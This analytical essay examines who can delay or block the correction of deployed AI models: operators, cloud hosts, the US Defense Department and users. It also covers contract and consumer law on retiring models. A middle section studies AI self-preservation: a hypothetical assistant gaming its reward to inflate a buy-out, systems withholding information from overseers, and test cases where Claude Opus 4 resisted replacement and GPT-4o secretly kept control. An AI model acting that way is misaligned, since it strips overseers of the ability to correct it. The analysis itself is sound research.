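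Surveys suggest greater dependence. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 US executives, and ITPro reports that 47% of enterprises would stop working properly if their main AI vendor cut off service the next day. Executives who have never tried to switch vendors can only guess at this, and Zapier benefits if they worry. Suddenly losing service would also be much more disruptive than a planned move to a corrected version.

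A large operator can delay a correction without leaving its provider by paying for dedicated capacity and keeping the old version. Companies rarely publish such contracts, so outsiders can't tell how often customers use them to keep a model with a known fault. Large customers may also want a correction made quickly. A bank whose assistant reveals account details has a strong reason to demand this, and its spending gives the provider a reason to comply.

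### Cloud hosts

Cloud companies handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says that no customer accounts for more than 10% of its revenue, but it evidently doesn't count cloud companies as customers, since splitting 48% among two or three of them would put at least one well above 10%. At least one cloud host therefore handles far more of Anthropic's revenue than any single customer provides.

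NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the prospectus's warning that the cloud hosts also make competing models and could favour them in pricing, placement or access to computing power. But Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power, so driving it out of their clouds would hurt them too. Listing Anthropic's models slightly lower in a menu would hurt a host much less than openly breaking with the company, and Anthropic would find it harder to prove.

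A cloud host can delay a correction without threatening anyone, by keeping to its own schedule for retiring models. If OpenAI were retiring GPT-5 to remove a dangerous fault, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could keep using the faulty model for eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown, unless Microsoft brought its date forward.

Hosts can also weaken a restriction on who may use a model. Azure and Amazon would have given Cursor's developers a way around OpenAI's cutoff. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customer checks vary by sales channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. A provider that wants to cut off a dangerous customer therefore needs the host's cooperation, and the host may have its own contract with that customer.

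### The Defense Department as customer and regulator

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and months of negotiation failed.

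On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Defense Department could instead have let its contract with Anthropic lapse and bought from another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the measures against Anthropic and calls the record behind them "slim".

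As a buyer, the department had little power over Anthropic. Its whole $200 million contract was worth about 0.6% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a far bigger threat because it affected what other companies could buy, which no private customer could do by moving its own account. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, although its revenue grew rapidly throughout.

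Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two separate laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The D.C. Circuit (2026) had refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during the case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court later upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found no retaliation, and accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

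That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse.

Each side could accuse the other of hold-up. The department feared that a supplier it depended on could withdraw or limit the service when it was needed most. Anthropic was defending limits it had already set, while the department sought better terms and punished the refusal by damaging Anthropic's other business. A government may reasonably decline to buy a tool that won't do what it wants, but the penalty went well beyond that. It is the part of the dispute that most resembles hold-up, even though one court found the designation lawful. Anthropic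 kept its limits, so the penalty did not win the concession.

The department also depended on Claude. It kept using ClaudeGov, the government version, and working with Anthropic after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court majority thought this work was limited. The law firm disagrees, but it advises contractors the ruling affects, so its reading may not be neutral.

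One part of the ruling could make models harder to correct. According to the firm's analysis, the court counted Anthropic's training of the model, and its theoretical ability to update it, as ways the company could manipulate it. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov after deployment. A provider needs to be able to update a model to correct it. If that ability counts as a security risk, a provider that wants military customers has reason to give it up, and the military will find it harder to get faults repaired.

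Three months after the designation, the government issued its order over Fable 5, which Anthropic could obey only because it still controlled the model. The government had objected to Anthropic's control over a model that the government itself used, but it relied on that control when it considered a model dangerous in other people's hands.

### Competition and stored context

Competition makes it easier for operators to refuse bad terms. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. It also cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in this market.

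Competition also helps correction when customers dislike the fault, but it can hinder correction when they like it. If a model invents invoice numbers, its customers want a repair and will leave a provider that is slow to make one. If a provider stops its model from flattering users, some of them will leave, and they can switch to a rival that still allows flattery. Easy switching increases these departures, which in the earlier worked example kept a provider from making a fix that would have protected outsiders. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that safety measures in general could slow its progress relative to competitors without them.

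Agents may make switching harder again. An agent that has worked for a company for a year may hold its documents, notes on past projects and instructions for dozens of routine tasks. Jan Karstens of Avantra, which automates business software, told ITPro that documents, slides and projects now live inside the AI tools themselves. He expects moving this data to become a real problem within 12 to 24 months. (Data-portability rules might ease it.)

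So far this is mostly a forecast. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. The increase could reflect growing lock-in, but it could also come from customers who are free to leave and like the product.

Stored context ties a customer to a provider more than to a particular model version. A provider can often carry a customer's files and notes over to its next model, while a rival can't access them. The provider can then impose a correction with less fear of losing customers, but it can also more easily raise prices or force an unnecessary upgrade. The customer's best protection is to keep its documents, instructions and tests in its own systems, where any model can use them.

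### The Collingridge dilemma

Bargaining power also changes with time. David Collingridge, a British academic, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its effects to choose the right changes. When cars were new, for example, a British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

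Unlike hold-up, this dilemma doesn't require anyone to make a threat. Fable 5 illustrates its early stage, when suspending such a new model was relatively easy but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the fault was. GPT-4o was at a later stage, since users had already built habits around it when the first lawsuit over a user's death reached a court.

The dispute over military use followed the same pattern. In 2024 the Defense Department could have settled its terms with Anthropic, or chosen another supplier, before it had built much on Claude. But it would have had to guess which uses it would want two years later. By the time the disagreement became clear in 2026, the military was already using Claude in classified systems.

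Frequent new models ease the dilemma because each release gives the provider another chance to make changes before customers come to depend on it. This works for faults specific to one version, but less well for behavior that successive versions share, such as fostering emotional reliance, or for stored context and long contracts that outlast any one model.

An agreement can also let a party postpone a decision until it knows the facts. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it reconsider after a sale, so it did not have to guess in advance who the buyer might be. But the right was temporary, so OpenAI had to give notice two weeks after SpaceX took over, before it could see how the new owner would treat its models.

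## Whether the AI system itself gains bargaining power

So far, all the parties with leverage have been people, companies or governments. An AI system could also gain leverage if it could obstruct its own correction, or get others to do so, until someone offered it better terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were considering this possibility when they wrote that advanced systems might need to be "bought out".

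### What a buy-out would involve

An AI system might not be able to bargain at all, because its designer chooses its purpose, whereas an employee brings her own interests to a job. But reward functions have gaps, so a system can pursue a goal that conflicts with what its designer intended.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it scores well on its stated reward at the expense of what people value. The flattering GPT-4o update fits this description, since it could win users' approval without any plan for its own future. A strongly strategic system would try to stop people from changing its reward or shutting it down. Only a strongly strategic system would need buying out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this part of their paper speculative because nobody knew whether such systems would ever exist.

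Suppose a provider rewards a support assistant for each ticket it closes, and it closes 100 a day. Customers complain that it closes tickets without solving their problems, so the provider plans to retrain it to check that a problem is solved before closing the ticket. It would then close only 70 a day. Because this would lower its score on the old measure, a strongly strategic assistant would try to prevent the retraining. To win its cooperation, the provider would have to offer something that raises that score, such as a permanent credit of 30 tickets a day, since the assistant would have no use for money.

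If the assistant expects this offer to credit it for whatever it stands to lose, it can save up easy tickets and close them all in the week before the change, raising its average to 120 and the credit to 50. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn of this kind of behaviour. The original reward affects the buy-out and can give the system a reason to increase the compensation needed for later changes, so they advise designers to plan for this when choosing the first reward. They also mention that systems uncertain about their own reward may value human correction as information, though the results they cite are mainly theoretical.

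### What the system would need

An AI system could demand concessions before accepting a correction only if it had fairly stable preferences about its own future, foresaw the correction, and had some way to resist it or to reward people for dropping it.

A model that runs on its provider's computers has little means of resisting correction, because the provider can retrain it or switch it off without its agreement. A car maker with the same power could recut a metalworking firm's dies without the firm's consent. The OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September 2026 apparently did so to get help with its task, not to avoid correction.

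Control over information could give a system more power than open resistance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. A provider always has the right to correct its model, but it can't use that right if it doesn't know something is wrong. A system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to preserve the old one. This would matter more if providers came to rely on AI systems to test and monitor other AI systems.

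Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that how readily a system requests human input might indicate how well its goals match those of its designers, because a badly aligned system loses more when humans intervene. But they note that such a system could request help only on questions where it has little to lose from the answer, so counting its requests would not be enough to judge its alignment.

### Resistance in fictional tests

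The main evidence of a model acting directly to avoid replacement comes from tests. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, and behaved in ways that concerned Anthropic only when the scenario left it no other option.

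This is a good reason to take the direct route seriously. Opus 4's response depended on what would replace it, which looks more like a preference than a reflex. But the testers told the model it would be replaced and removed the acceptable ways to respond, so the results don't show how often a model would resist in ordinary use. Anthropic's summary also describes resistance rather than bargaining, since it mentions no model that offered to accept replacement in return for something.

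It is also uncertain how stable these preferences are. According to iAfrica, Steven Adler, a former research leader at OpenAI, asked GPT-4o to play the part of safety-critical software for uses such as scuba diving. The model could hand over to a safer program or secretly remain in control. It stayed in control in up to 72% of scenarios, but the result varied significantly with how the scenario was framed. A preference that changes with the wording of a question is a poor basis for a long negotiation, but it may still be dangerous because a system could do harm by acting on it once.

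### Users as the model's defenders

A model that cannot resist correction itself could still be hard to correct if its users defended it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee who hoped that GPT-4o would die soon. Wu confirms his employment from a July 2026 list whose signatories had to prove where they worked.

Roon later apologised for his wording but stood by his reasoning. In VentureBeat's paraphrase, he argued that training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. The model had become so good at catering to people, he argued, that it led them to resist its retirement. He therefore saw the campaign to save it as further evidence that it was unsafe. Keeman and Keeman relay a similar warning from one researcher, who considered users' attachment itself a safety concern.

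On this argument, a model could gain bargaining power without wanting anything. Training rewards a model for pleasing people, the people it pleases use it more, and some of them campaign when the provider tries to remove it. VentureBeat describes this loop as a kind of self-preservation without literal agency. Even that may be too strong, since people also campaign to save cafés and television programmes without anyone calling it self-preservation.

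Unlike a café, a chatbot can help with the campaign to keep it. If a user asks for a petition against the model's retirement, a model trained to be agreeable will probably write a good one. Fortune (2026) reports that some users were using the original GPT-4o to train their own replacements for it. Users started these projects, but the model's usefulness and agreeableness made them easier.

Selection could also favour models that users will defend. If providers repeatedly extend the life of popular models and copy the traits their users defend, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, models may become harder to withdraw without any model or designer intending it. One case can't establish a trend, and OpenAI's refusal to reverse GPT-4o's second removal is evidence against one.

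### What the users say they were defending

Campaigners reply that they were protecting something of value and that Roon's account treats them as puppets. In a press release, the #keep4o community complains that critics see only sycophancy, while users rely on the model as a "sophisticated cognitive prosthetic". The community says that 94% of the users surveyed found steady use of GPT-4o to be a "cognitive bridge", and that GPT-5.2 met none of the accessibility needs described in the release. The campaign ran the survey itself, and the zero success rate for GPT-5.2 suggests that few satisfied users of that model took part. Still, some respondents may well have lost an aid that worked for them.

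Others objected to what they saw as contempt from OpenAI's staff. The #keep4o community's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, a Chinese-language press release, calls Roon's post deliberately hostile to a grieving user. In TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life*, a user called Mimi accuses executives and developers of openly mocking people who had "found a way to heal".

Many of the arguments in the campaign would make sense for any product. Lai found that paying customers in particular described GPT-4o's removal as a violation of their professional autonomy. In Wu's collection, 34% of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason for keeping the model, the highest such share among the main reasons. A person can believe that subscribers deserve a choice without having any bond with GPT-4o. (An attached user might also prefer to argue about rights, because it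 sounds less personal.)

A similar dispute arose over *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay about AI personas that users help to spread. One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites because a host doesn't normally volunteer. The commenter argued that the users' behaviour is better described as misguided altruism if they believe they are helping fellow sentient beings in a precarious position.

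Both sides may be partly right about GPT-4o. A model can give a user real help and also flatter him into overestimating it, and he may not be able to tell the two apart. Whichever account is right, the provider faces the same protest and the people harmed by the fault face the same delay. The accounts differ mainly in how much weight the provider should give to the defenders' wishes.

No evidence shows that a deployed model has deliberately used its users' attachment to block its own correction. Such evidence might include conversations in which a model raised its retirement unprompted and urged users to campaign, especially if it did so more often after learning that its retirement was near. Researchers would also need to rule out that the model was echoing what users had written. OpenAI holds the conversations that could settle this for GPT-4o. Petitions and posts on X can't settle it because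 they don't show why the model answered users as it did.

### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

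Anthropic first tried interviewing a model about its retirement with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were broadly neutral about being retired, but included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its Claude app could keep using the model and that developers could request API access. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them, and they set a high bar for vetoing one.

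Anthropic gives four reasons for its approach to retiring models. Some models behave badly in tests when they face replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers lose something when old models disappear, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls the last reason the most speculative.

Continued access mainly serves users and researchers. In replies Anthropic published, Opus 3 wrote that it was at peace with its retirement, though it hoped its "spark" would endure in some form. Anthropic says it chose the model partly because many people inside and outside the company loved it. Access is also the expensive part, since Anthropic says its costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It made no commitment to keep other models available.

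The newsletter is closer to a concession to the model. Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and Anthropic suggested a blog, which the model accepted. Agreeing to an interviewer's suggestion is thin evidence of a strong preference, and Anthropic warns that context can bias what a model says in these interviews. The newsletter also didn't result from hold-up, since Opus 3 could not stop its retirement and Anthropic decided what to offer.

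### Whether it is wise to accommodate models

Anthropic's safety reason most resembles a buy-out. The company wants to train models to respond better to replacement, and also to make retirement less objectionable to them so that they have less reason to resist. The second aim amounts to making a small concession now in case a future model has the power to demand a larger one.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts Anthropic's other three reasons but rejects this one. He argues that if people adopt a policy because they fear an AI will otherwise do something dangerous, they should not have deployed that AI. This is a sound rule for deciding whether to release a model, but it is less helpful to a provider that discovers the problem after release and may need to remove the model safely.

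He also argues that preserving weights could be reckless. A provider might discover that a model already in use has an extremely dangerous ability, for instance in building biological weapons. Withdrawing it would end ordinary access, but outsiders could still steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. Anthropic's commitment includes no exception for this case. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested storing such a model offline under maximum security for study, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion. The risk is much smaller for most faults, such as flattery, which affect nobody while the model is in storage.

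The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* argues that the newsletter and the talk of model preferences encourage vulnerable people to attribute consciousness to chatbots, and that Anthropic is risking those people's mental health for publicity. If that is right, measures meant to make retiring a model easier could make it harder, since users who think a model has feelings have more reason to oppose its retirement.

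The case for Anthropic's measures is that most of them require few resources and the moral question is open. Preserving weights lets the company reverse a mistake, whether the mistake concerns users, research or the model's own interests. Models trained later may also learn from public accounts how a company treated earlier ones, and a good record might make them less likely to resist. Anthropic has not shown that its measures have this effect.

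A model could also gain bargaining power from its provider's promises. If Anthropic bound itself to follow the preferences that models express, a model could obstruct a correction by objecting to it in an interview. For now, Anthropic says only that acting on such preferences is worthwhile at least when the cost is low, so it still makes the decision. Keeping Opus 3 available after its retirement may still strengthen users' position. By Hart and Moore's reasoning, people who love the next Claude model to be retired may feel entitled to the same access, although Anthropic never promised it.

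## Contract terms that let providers change the service

Contracts give little support to users who feel entitled to keep a retired model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use a unilateral modification clause, which lets one party change the terms or the service without the other's renewed agreement. Such a clause confirms that the provider holds the residual rights, in Grossman and Hart's terms. Its legal force depends on the wording, the country and whether the customer is a consumer or a business.

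### Changing the terms and changing the service

Suppose a man pays for a chatbot that he talks to every evening. The provider adds a clause to the contract that stops him from suing it in court, and a month later it replaces the model without changing the contract. The new clause binds him only if the law treats him as having agreed to it. The provider can replace the model without his agreement, as long as the existing terms allow it and the law lets the provider rely on them.

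Most corrections resemble the April change, but the best-known American cases concern changes like the one in March. Those cases are therefore only a rough guide to what happens when a provider removes a model.

The man would also struggle to show that the new model breaks the contract if the contract never described the old one. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None of the terms clearly described the features the customer would get or gave any assurance about quality or stability. Without such promises, a provider can more easily correct a model, for example by removing a flattering tone, but it can also more easily substitute a weaker model to save money.

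### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), including the versions for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland and for the UK. The row on Google relies on Pandit and colleagues. The last row comes from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, which covers businesses and developers.

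| Contract | Notice that the service will get worse | What the customer may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | None promised unless OpenAI discontinues a service | Leave, with a refund of prepaid services only if OpenAI discontinues them |
| OpenAI, consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | 30 days if the change is materially adverse | Leave, with no stated refund |
| Anthropic, consumers elsewhere | None promised | Cancel, normally without a refund |
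| Anthropic, consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | 30 days where feasible if the change is material | Cancel, with a refund for the unused part of the subscription |
| Google, Gemini consumers in the EU | None for changes to the service, 30 days for changes to the terms | Accept new terms or leave |
| OpenAI, businesses | Notice of a material reduction, with no minimum period | Decide within five business days whether to end the agreement |

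Outside Europe, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice only of adverse changes "to these Terms". Replacing a model changes the service, not the terms, so the promise doesn't cover it. The European version promises 30 days' notice of any change that materially harms the customer. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. If the European clause read this way at the time, a subscriber there could have argued that OpenAI owed another 15 days. OpenAI could have replied that losing one model among several was not a material harm.

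The European terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally require notice of serious changes, so Pandit and colleagues' finding that all six providers may change the service without notice is too broad. Both companies can make minor changes without notice, and Anthropic also exempts emergencies, including abuse, legal requirements and security problems. OpenAI lists safety among its reasons for changing the service, so both companies have room to correct a dangerous model.

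Anthropic's European refund covers only subscriptions bought through its website. Subscriptions bought through an app store follow that store's rules. Anthropic also forbids European consumers to use the service for business and accepts no liability for lost business. A freelance writer who built her working routine around Claude on a personal subscription could therefore get back the unused part of her fee, but nothing for the work she lost.

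People who build a custom GPT inside ChatGPT have even less protection. OpenAI's *Service Terms* allow the company to remove one at any time, for any reason and without notice.

### What a business can do about a worse model

An operator's right to leave is limited. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI tells the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of leaving. Kim found that many developers migrate only months after a model has shut down, so the five days will often pass before an operator has run its tests. The right doesn't apply to beta features.

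Leaving can also be expensive. When the agreement ends, the customer must immediately pay any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment, unless it ended the agreement "for cause". The clause on updates does not establish whether leaving because of an update counts as cause. If leaving for that reason does not count, an operator that committed to spend $1 million in a year, and had spent $400,000 when an update broke its product, would owe the remaining $600,000 on leaving.

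Users of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots got about half of the six months' notice that OpenAI promises. In the agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the page containing the six-month promise counts as documentation, an operator could claim that OpenAI broke the warranty, though OpenAI might answer that its exception for safety or compliance applied.

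Even a customer who wins a claim might recover little. Each side has 30 days to fix a material breach before the other may end the agreement over it. OpenAI generally excludes liability for lost profits and limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A small firm that paid OpenAI $5,000 in that period and spent $80,000 worth of engineers' time on an urgent migration could normally recover no more than $5,000, and it would have to pursue the claim through arbitration.

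Customers can sometimes get terms that the provider can't change on its own. OpenAI promises to cover certain legal claims against its business customers, and it can't materially weaken that protection without the customer's written agreement. A large operator could try to negotiate a similar guarantee that a model will stay available, which would in effect let the operator veto the model's retirement.

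These details may have changed. OpenAI updated the agreement on 1 December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, let either side end the agreement without a reason, although each must give a different amount of notice.

### How far American courts enforce these clauses

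Bank of America's account agreements allowed it to change their terms. The bank relied on this power when it sent customers a notice with their bills saying that disputes would go to arbitration or a private referee instead of an ordinary court. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeal court held that the power did not cover a new kind of term that the original agreements had not dealt with and that customers could not reasonably have expected. It also held that the bank had to use the power in good faith.

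A chatbot customer can hardly claim that new models were unexpected. In its terms, which are governed by California law outside Europe, OpenAI tells users that it continuously develops its services. Anthropic warns that its services "are novel and will change". The duty of good faith might still help a customer whose provider invented a safety problem to force them onto a more expensive model, but the customer would have to prove that the reason was false, and the provider may be the only one with the evidence.

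*Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) concerned a telephone company that added charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions by posting a new contract on its website. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years and said he didn't know about the change. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that customers don't have to keep checking a website for new terms. It reasoned that the posted contract was an offer, which Douglas could not accept without having seen it.

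The same court applied this reasoning in *Jackson v. Amazon.com* (2023). Amazon argued that a delivery driver had accepted its 2019 terms by continuing to work after it emailed them to drivers. The court found too little evidence that he had received proper notice, so the 2016 terms still governed the dispute. Continued use can count as agreement, but only if the company can prove it gave clear notice.

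These decisions cast doubt on part of Anthropic's general consumer terms, under which a user accepts new terms by continuing to use the service after the company posts them on its website. OpenAI's adverse changes are more likely to be enforceable, because the company promises to announce them by email or inside the product. But defeating either company's new terms would not help a user who wants an old model back, because the earlier terms would then apply, and those normally let the provider change the service too.

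### Promises that promise nothing

A promise is illusory if the person making it is free not to keep it. For example, "I will sell you my car if I still feel like it on Friday" commits the speaker to nothing. A company's promises to a customer may be illusory for the same reason if the company can rewrite any part of the contract at any time.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), customers sued the video-rental chain for sharing their rental choices with Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration. A federal trial court in Texas refused. Blockbuster could change its terms at any time, and nothing stopped it from applying a change to disputes that had already arisen. It could therefore have required customers to arbitrate while exempting itself, so the court treated Blockbuster's promise to arbitrate as illusory.

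OpenAI's terms largely avoid this defect. Users outside Europe can reject an update to the arbitration terms within 30 days and keep the version they last accepted. In Europe, changes apply only going forward.

A subscription can raise the same problem. Outside Europe, Anthropic's terms let it discontinue its service at any time without notice, accept no liability for doing so and normally give no refunds. Taken literally, these terms would let the company accept a year's payment and stop the service the next day, although it also commits to trying to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a service. A court might prevent such an abrupt cutoff by implying a duty of good faith instead of finding the whole promise illusory.

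Either way, the argument could free the customer from his own obligations, or from a clause such as the one on arbitration. It would not give him what he wants, which is to oblige the provider to keep a particular model running.

### The Restatement and the FTC's warning

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, approved its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* in 2022. Courts often consult the institute's restatements but don't have to follow them. Under this restatement's general rule, a business that wants to change a standard term in a continuing contract must give the consumer reasonable notice, a chance to review the new term, and the option to reject it and carry on under the old one.

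The contract may set up a different procedure as long as the consumer still gets reasonable notice and can leave without unreasonable cost, loss of value or personal burden. The business must also propose the change in good faith, and the change can't undermine a promise in the original bargain.

A user who had spent a year with one companion could argue that leaving would be a heavy personal burden. The argument doesn't quite fit the rule, which covers changes to terms, because he is objecting to a change in the service. He would have a better case if the provider had sold the subscription by promising a named model for the whole year, since that promise would be part of the bargain.

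The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, published a warning in February 2024 titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. It addressed cases where a company promises to keep customers' information private, then gives itself permission to train AI on it through an inconspicuous, retroactive edit to its terms. The warning did not cover replacing a model, but by similar reasoning the FTC might object if a company advertised one model and quietly supplied a worse one under the same name.

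### What European law adds

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) applies to terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract still binds the parties if it can work without the unfair term.

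An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business change the contract's terms without a valid reason specified in the contract, or change the characteristics of the product or service without a valid reason. For contracts with no fixed end, the annex allows the business to reserve a power to change the terms if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. The list is only indicative, so a court must still judge each clause in its context.

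Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive (2019) is more specific. It covers consumers who receive digital content or a digital service over a period of time, which should include a chatbot subscription. The provider may make a change that goes beyond keeping the service in conformity, meaning up to the standard that the contract and the law require, only on these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
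2. The change brings no additional cost to the consumer.
3. The provider explains the change clearly.
4. If the change would harm the consumer's access or use more than slightly, the provider also gives reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The notice must explain the change, its timing and the consumer's right to leave.

A consumer who suffers more than minor harm may end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She loses this right if the provider lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

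A provider can abuse a right to change the service if that right is broad enough to cover unforeseen faults. American contract law mostly leaves this problem to good faith, whereas Article 19 requires a valid reason for the change. The provider can still remove a dangerous fault, but courts have a ground for refusing a change that only exploits customers.

### Removing a favourite model under Article 19

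Suppose a woman in Dublin pays €240 on 1 December for a year's use of a chatbot app. It offers five models, but she almost always uses the same one. On 1 March the provider emails her that it will remove that model on 31 March. The subscription price won't change. The contract, much like OpenAI's, lets the provider change the service for safety reasons or in the usual course of developing it.

The provider might remove the model because it gives dangerous medical advice. If that advice puts the service below the required standard and removing the model is necessary to fix the problem, Article 19 may not restrict the provider. The customer might reply that a filter would have been enough. The provider would then have to meet Article 19's conditions, but it could do so fairly easily, since the contract names safety as a reason for changing the service, she pays nothing more, and the provider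 gave her 30 days' warning by email.

Her right to leave would depend on how much the change harms her use of the service. Under the directive's preamble, this assessment is objective and based on the nature and purpose of the service and on features normal for its type, so attachment is hard to fit into the test. If the four remaining models can do everything the old one did, a court might call the harm minor, even if she is grieving. She would have a stronger claim if only the old model could read her scanned notes aloud.

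If the harm is more than minor, she has until 30 April to leave. If she leaves on 31 March, she will have used four months of her subscription, so she should get about €160 back. The provider can't avoid this by letting her keep the old model, because the old model would still give the dangerous advice and might not meet the required standard.

The contract doesn't mention cost, so a provider that removes a safe model because it is expensive to run would have to rely on the usual course of developing its service. That phrase is so broad that a court might refuse to treat it as a specified reason. OpenAI makes this weakness worse by presenting its list of reasons as examples.

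According to the directive's preamble, valid reasons for changing a service could include adapting it to a new technical environment or to more users, as well as other important operational needs. Freeing scarce computing power so that more people can use the service fits this description better than raising profits does. OpenAI gave roughly the first of these reasons for its rule of retiring ChatGPT models from two generations back. A provider that wants to retire models for this reason would be wise to state it in the contract.

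In this version, the provider could prevent her from leaving with a refund by keeping the old model available to her at no extra charge. But it would save very little, since most of the expense comes from keeping the model in service. Charging her an extra €10 a month for the old model, as some Reddit users proposed for GPT-5.6, would not remove her right to leave, because Article 19 requires the unmodified version to come without additional cost.

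If the provider had no valid reason for the change, the user could probably argue that the service no longer conforms to the contract and ask the provider to restore the previous model. The provider could refuse if that was impossible or disproportionately expensive, and she could then seek a lower price or end the contract. Of the user's legal arguments, this one comes closest to a veto over a change. It is much stronger against changes made to cut costs than against changes made for safety, which is sensible if dangerous models are to be corrected quickly.

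### The UK, and the lack of a clear precedent

The UK did not adopt Article 19. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a trader modify digital content if the contract allows it, provided that the content still matches its description and remains of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose. The Act also has its own list of terms that may be unfair, including those that let a trader change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. It does not include Article 19's specific right to leave after a harmful change, but Anthropic gives British consumers the same notice and refund as those in the EEA.

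It is unclear whether any court or regulator has yet applied these rules to the replacement of an AI model. In the American cases above, courts decided whether a bank, a telephone company, a video-rental chain and an online retailer could send disputes to arbitration. A judge could reasonably treat the loss of a model differently.

OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe also make a public ruling less likely. They require most consumers to bring claims individually through arbitration unless they opted out in time. They also limit OpenAI's liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever is larger. A subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, which gives few lawyers a reason to take the case.

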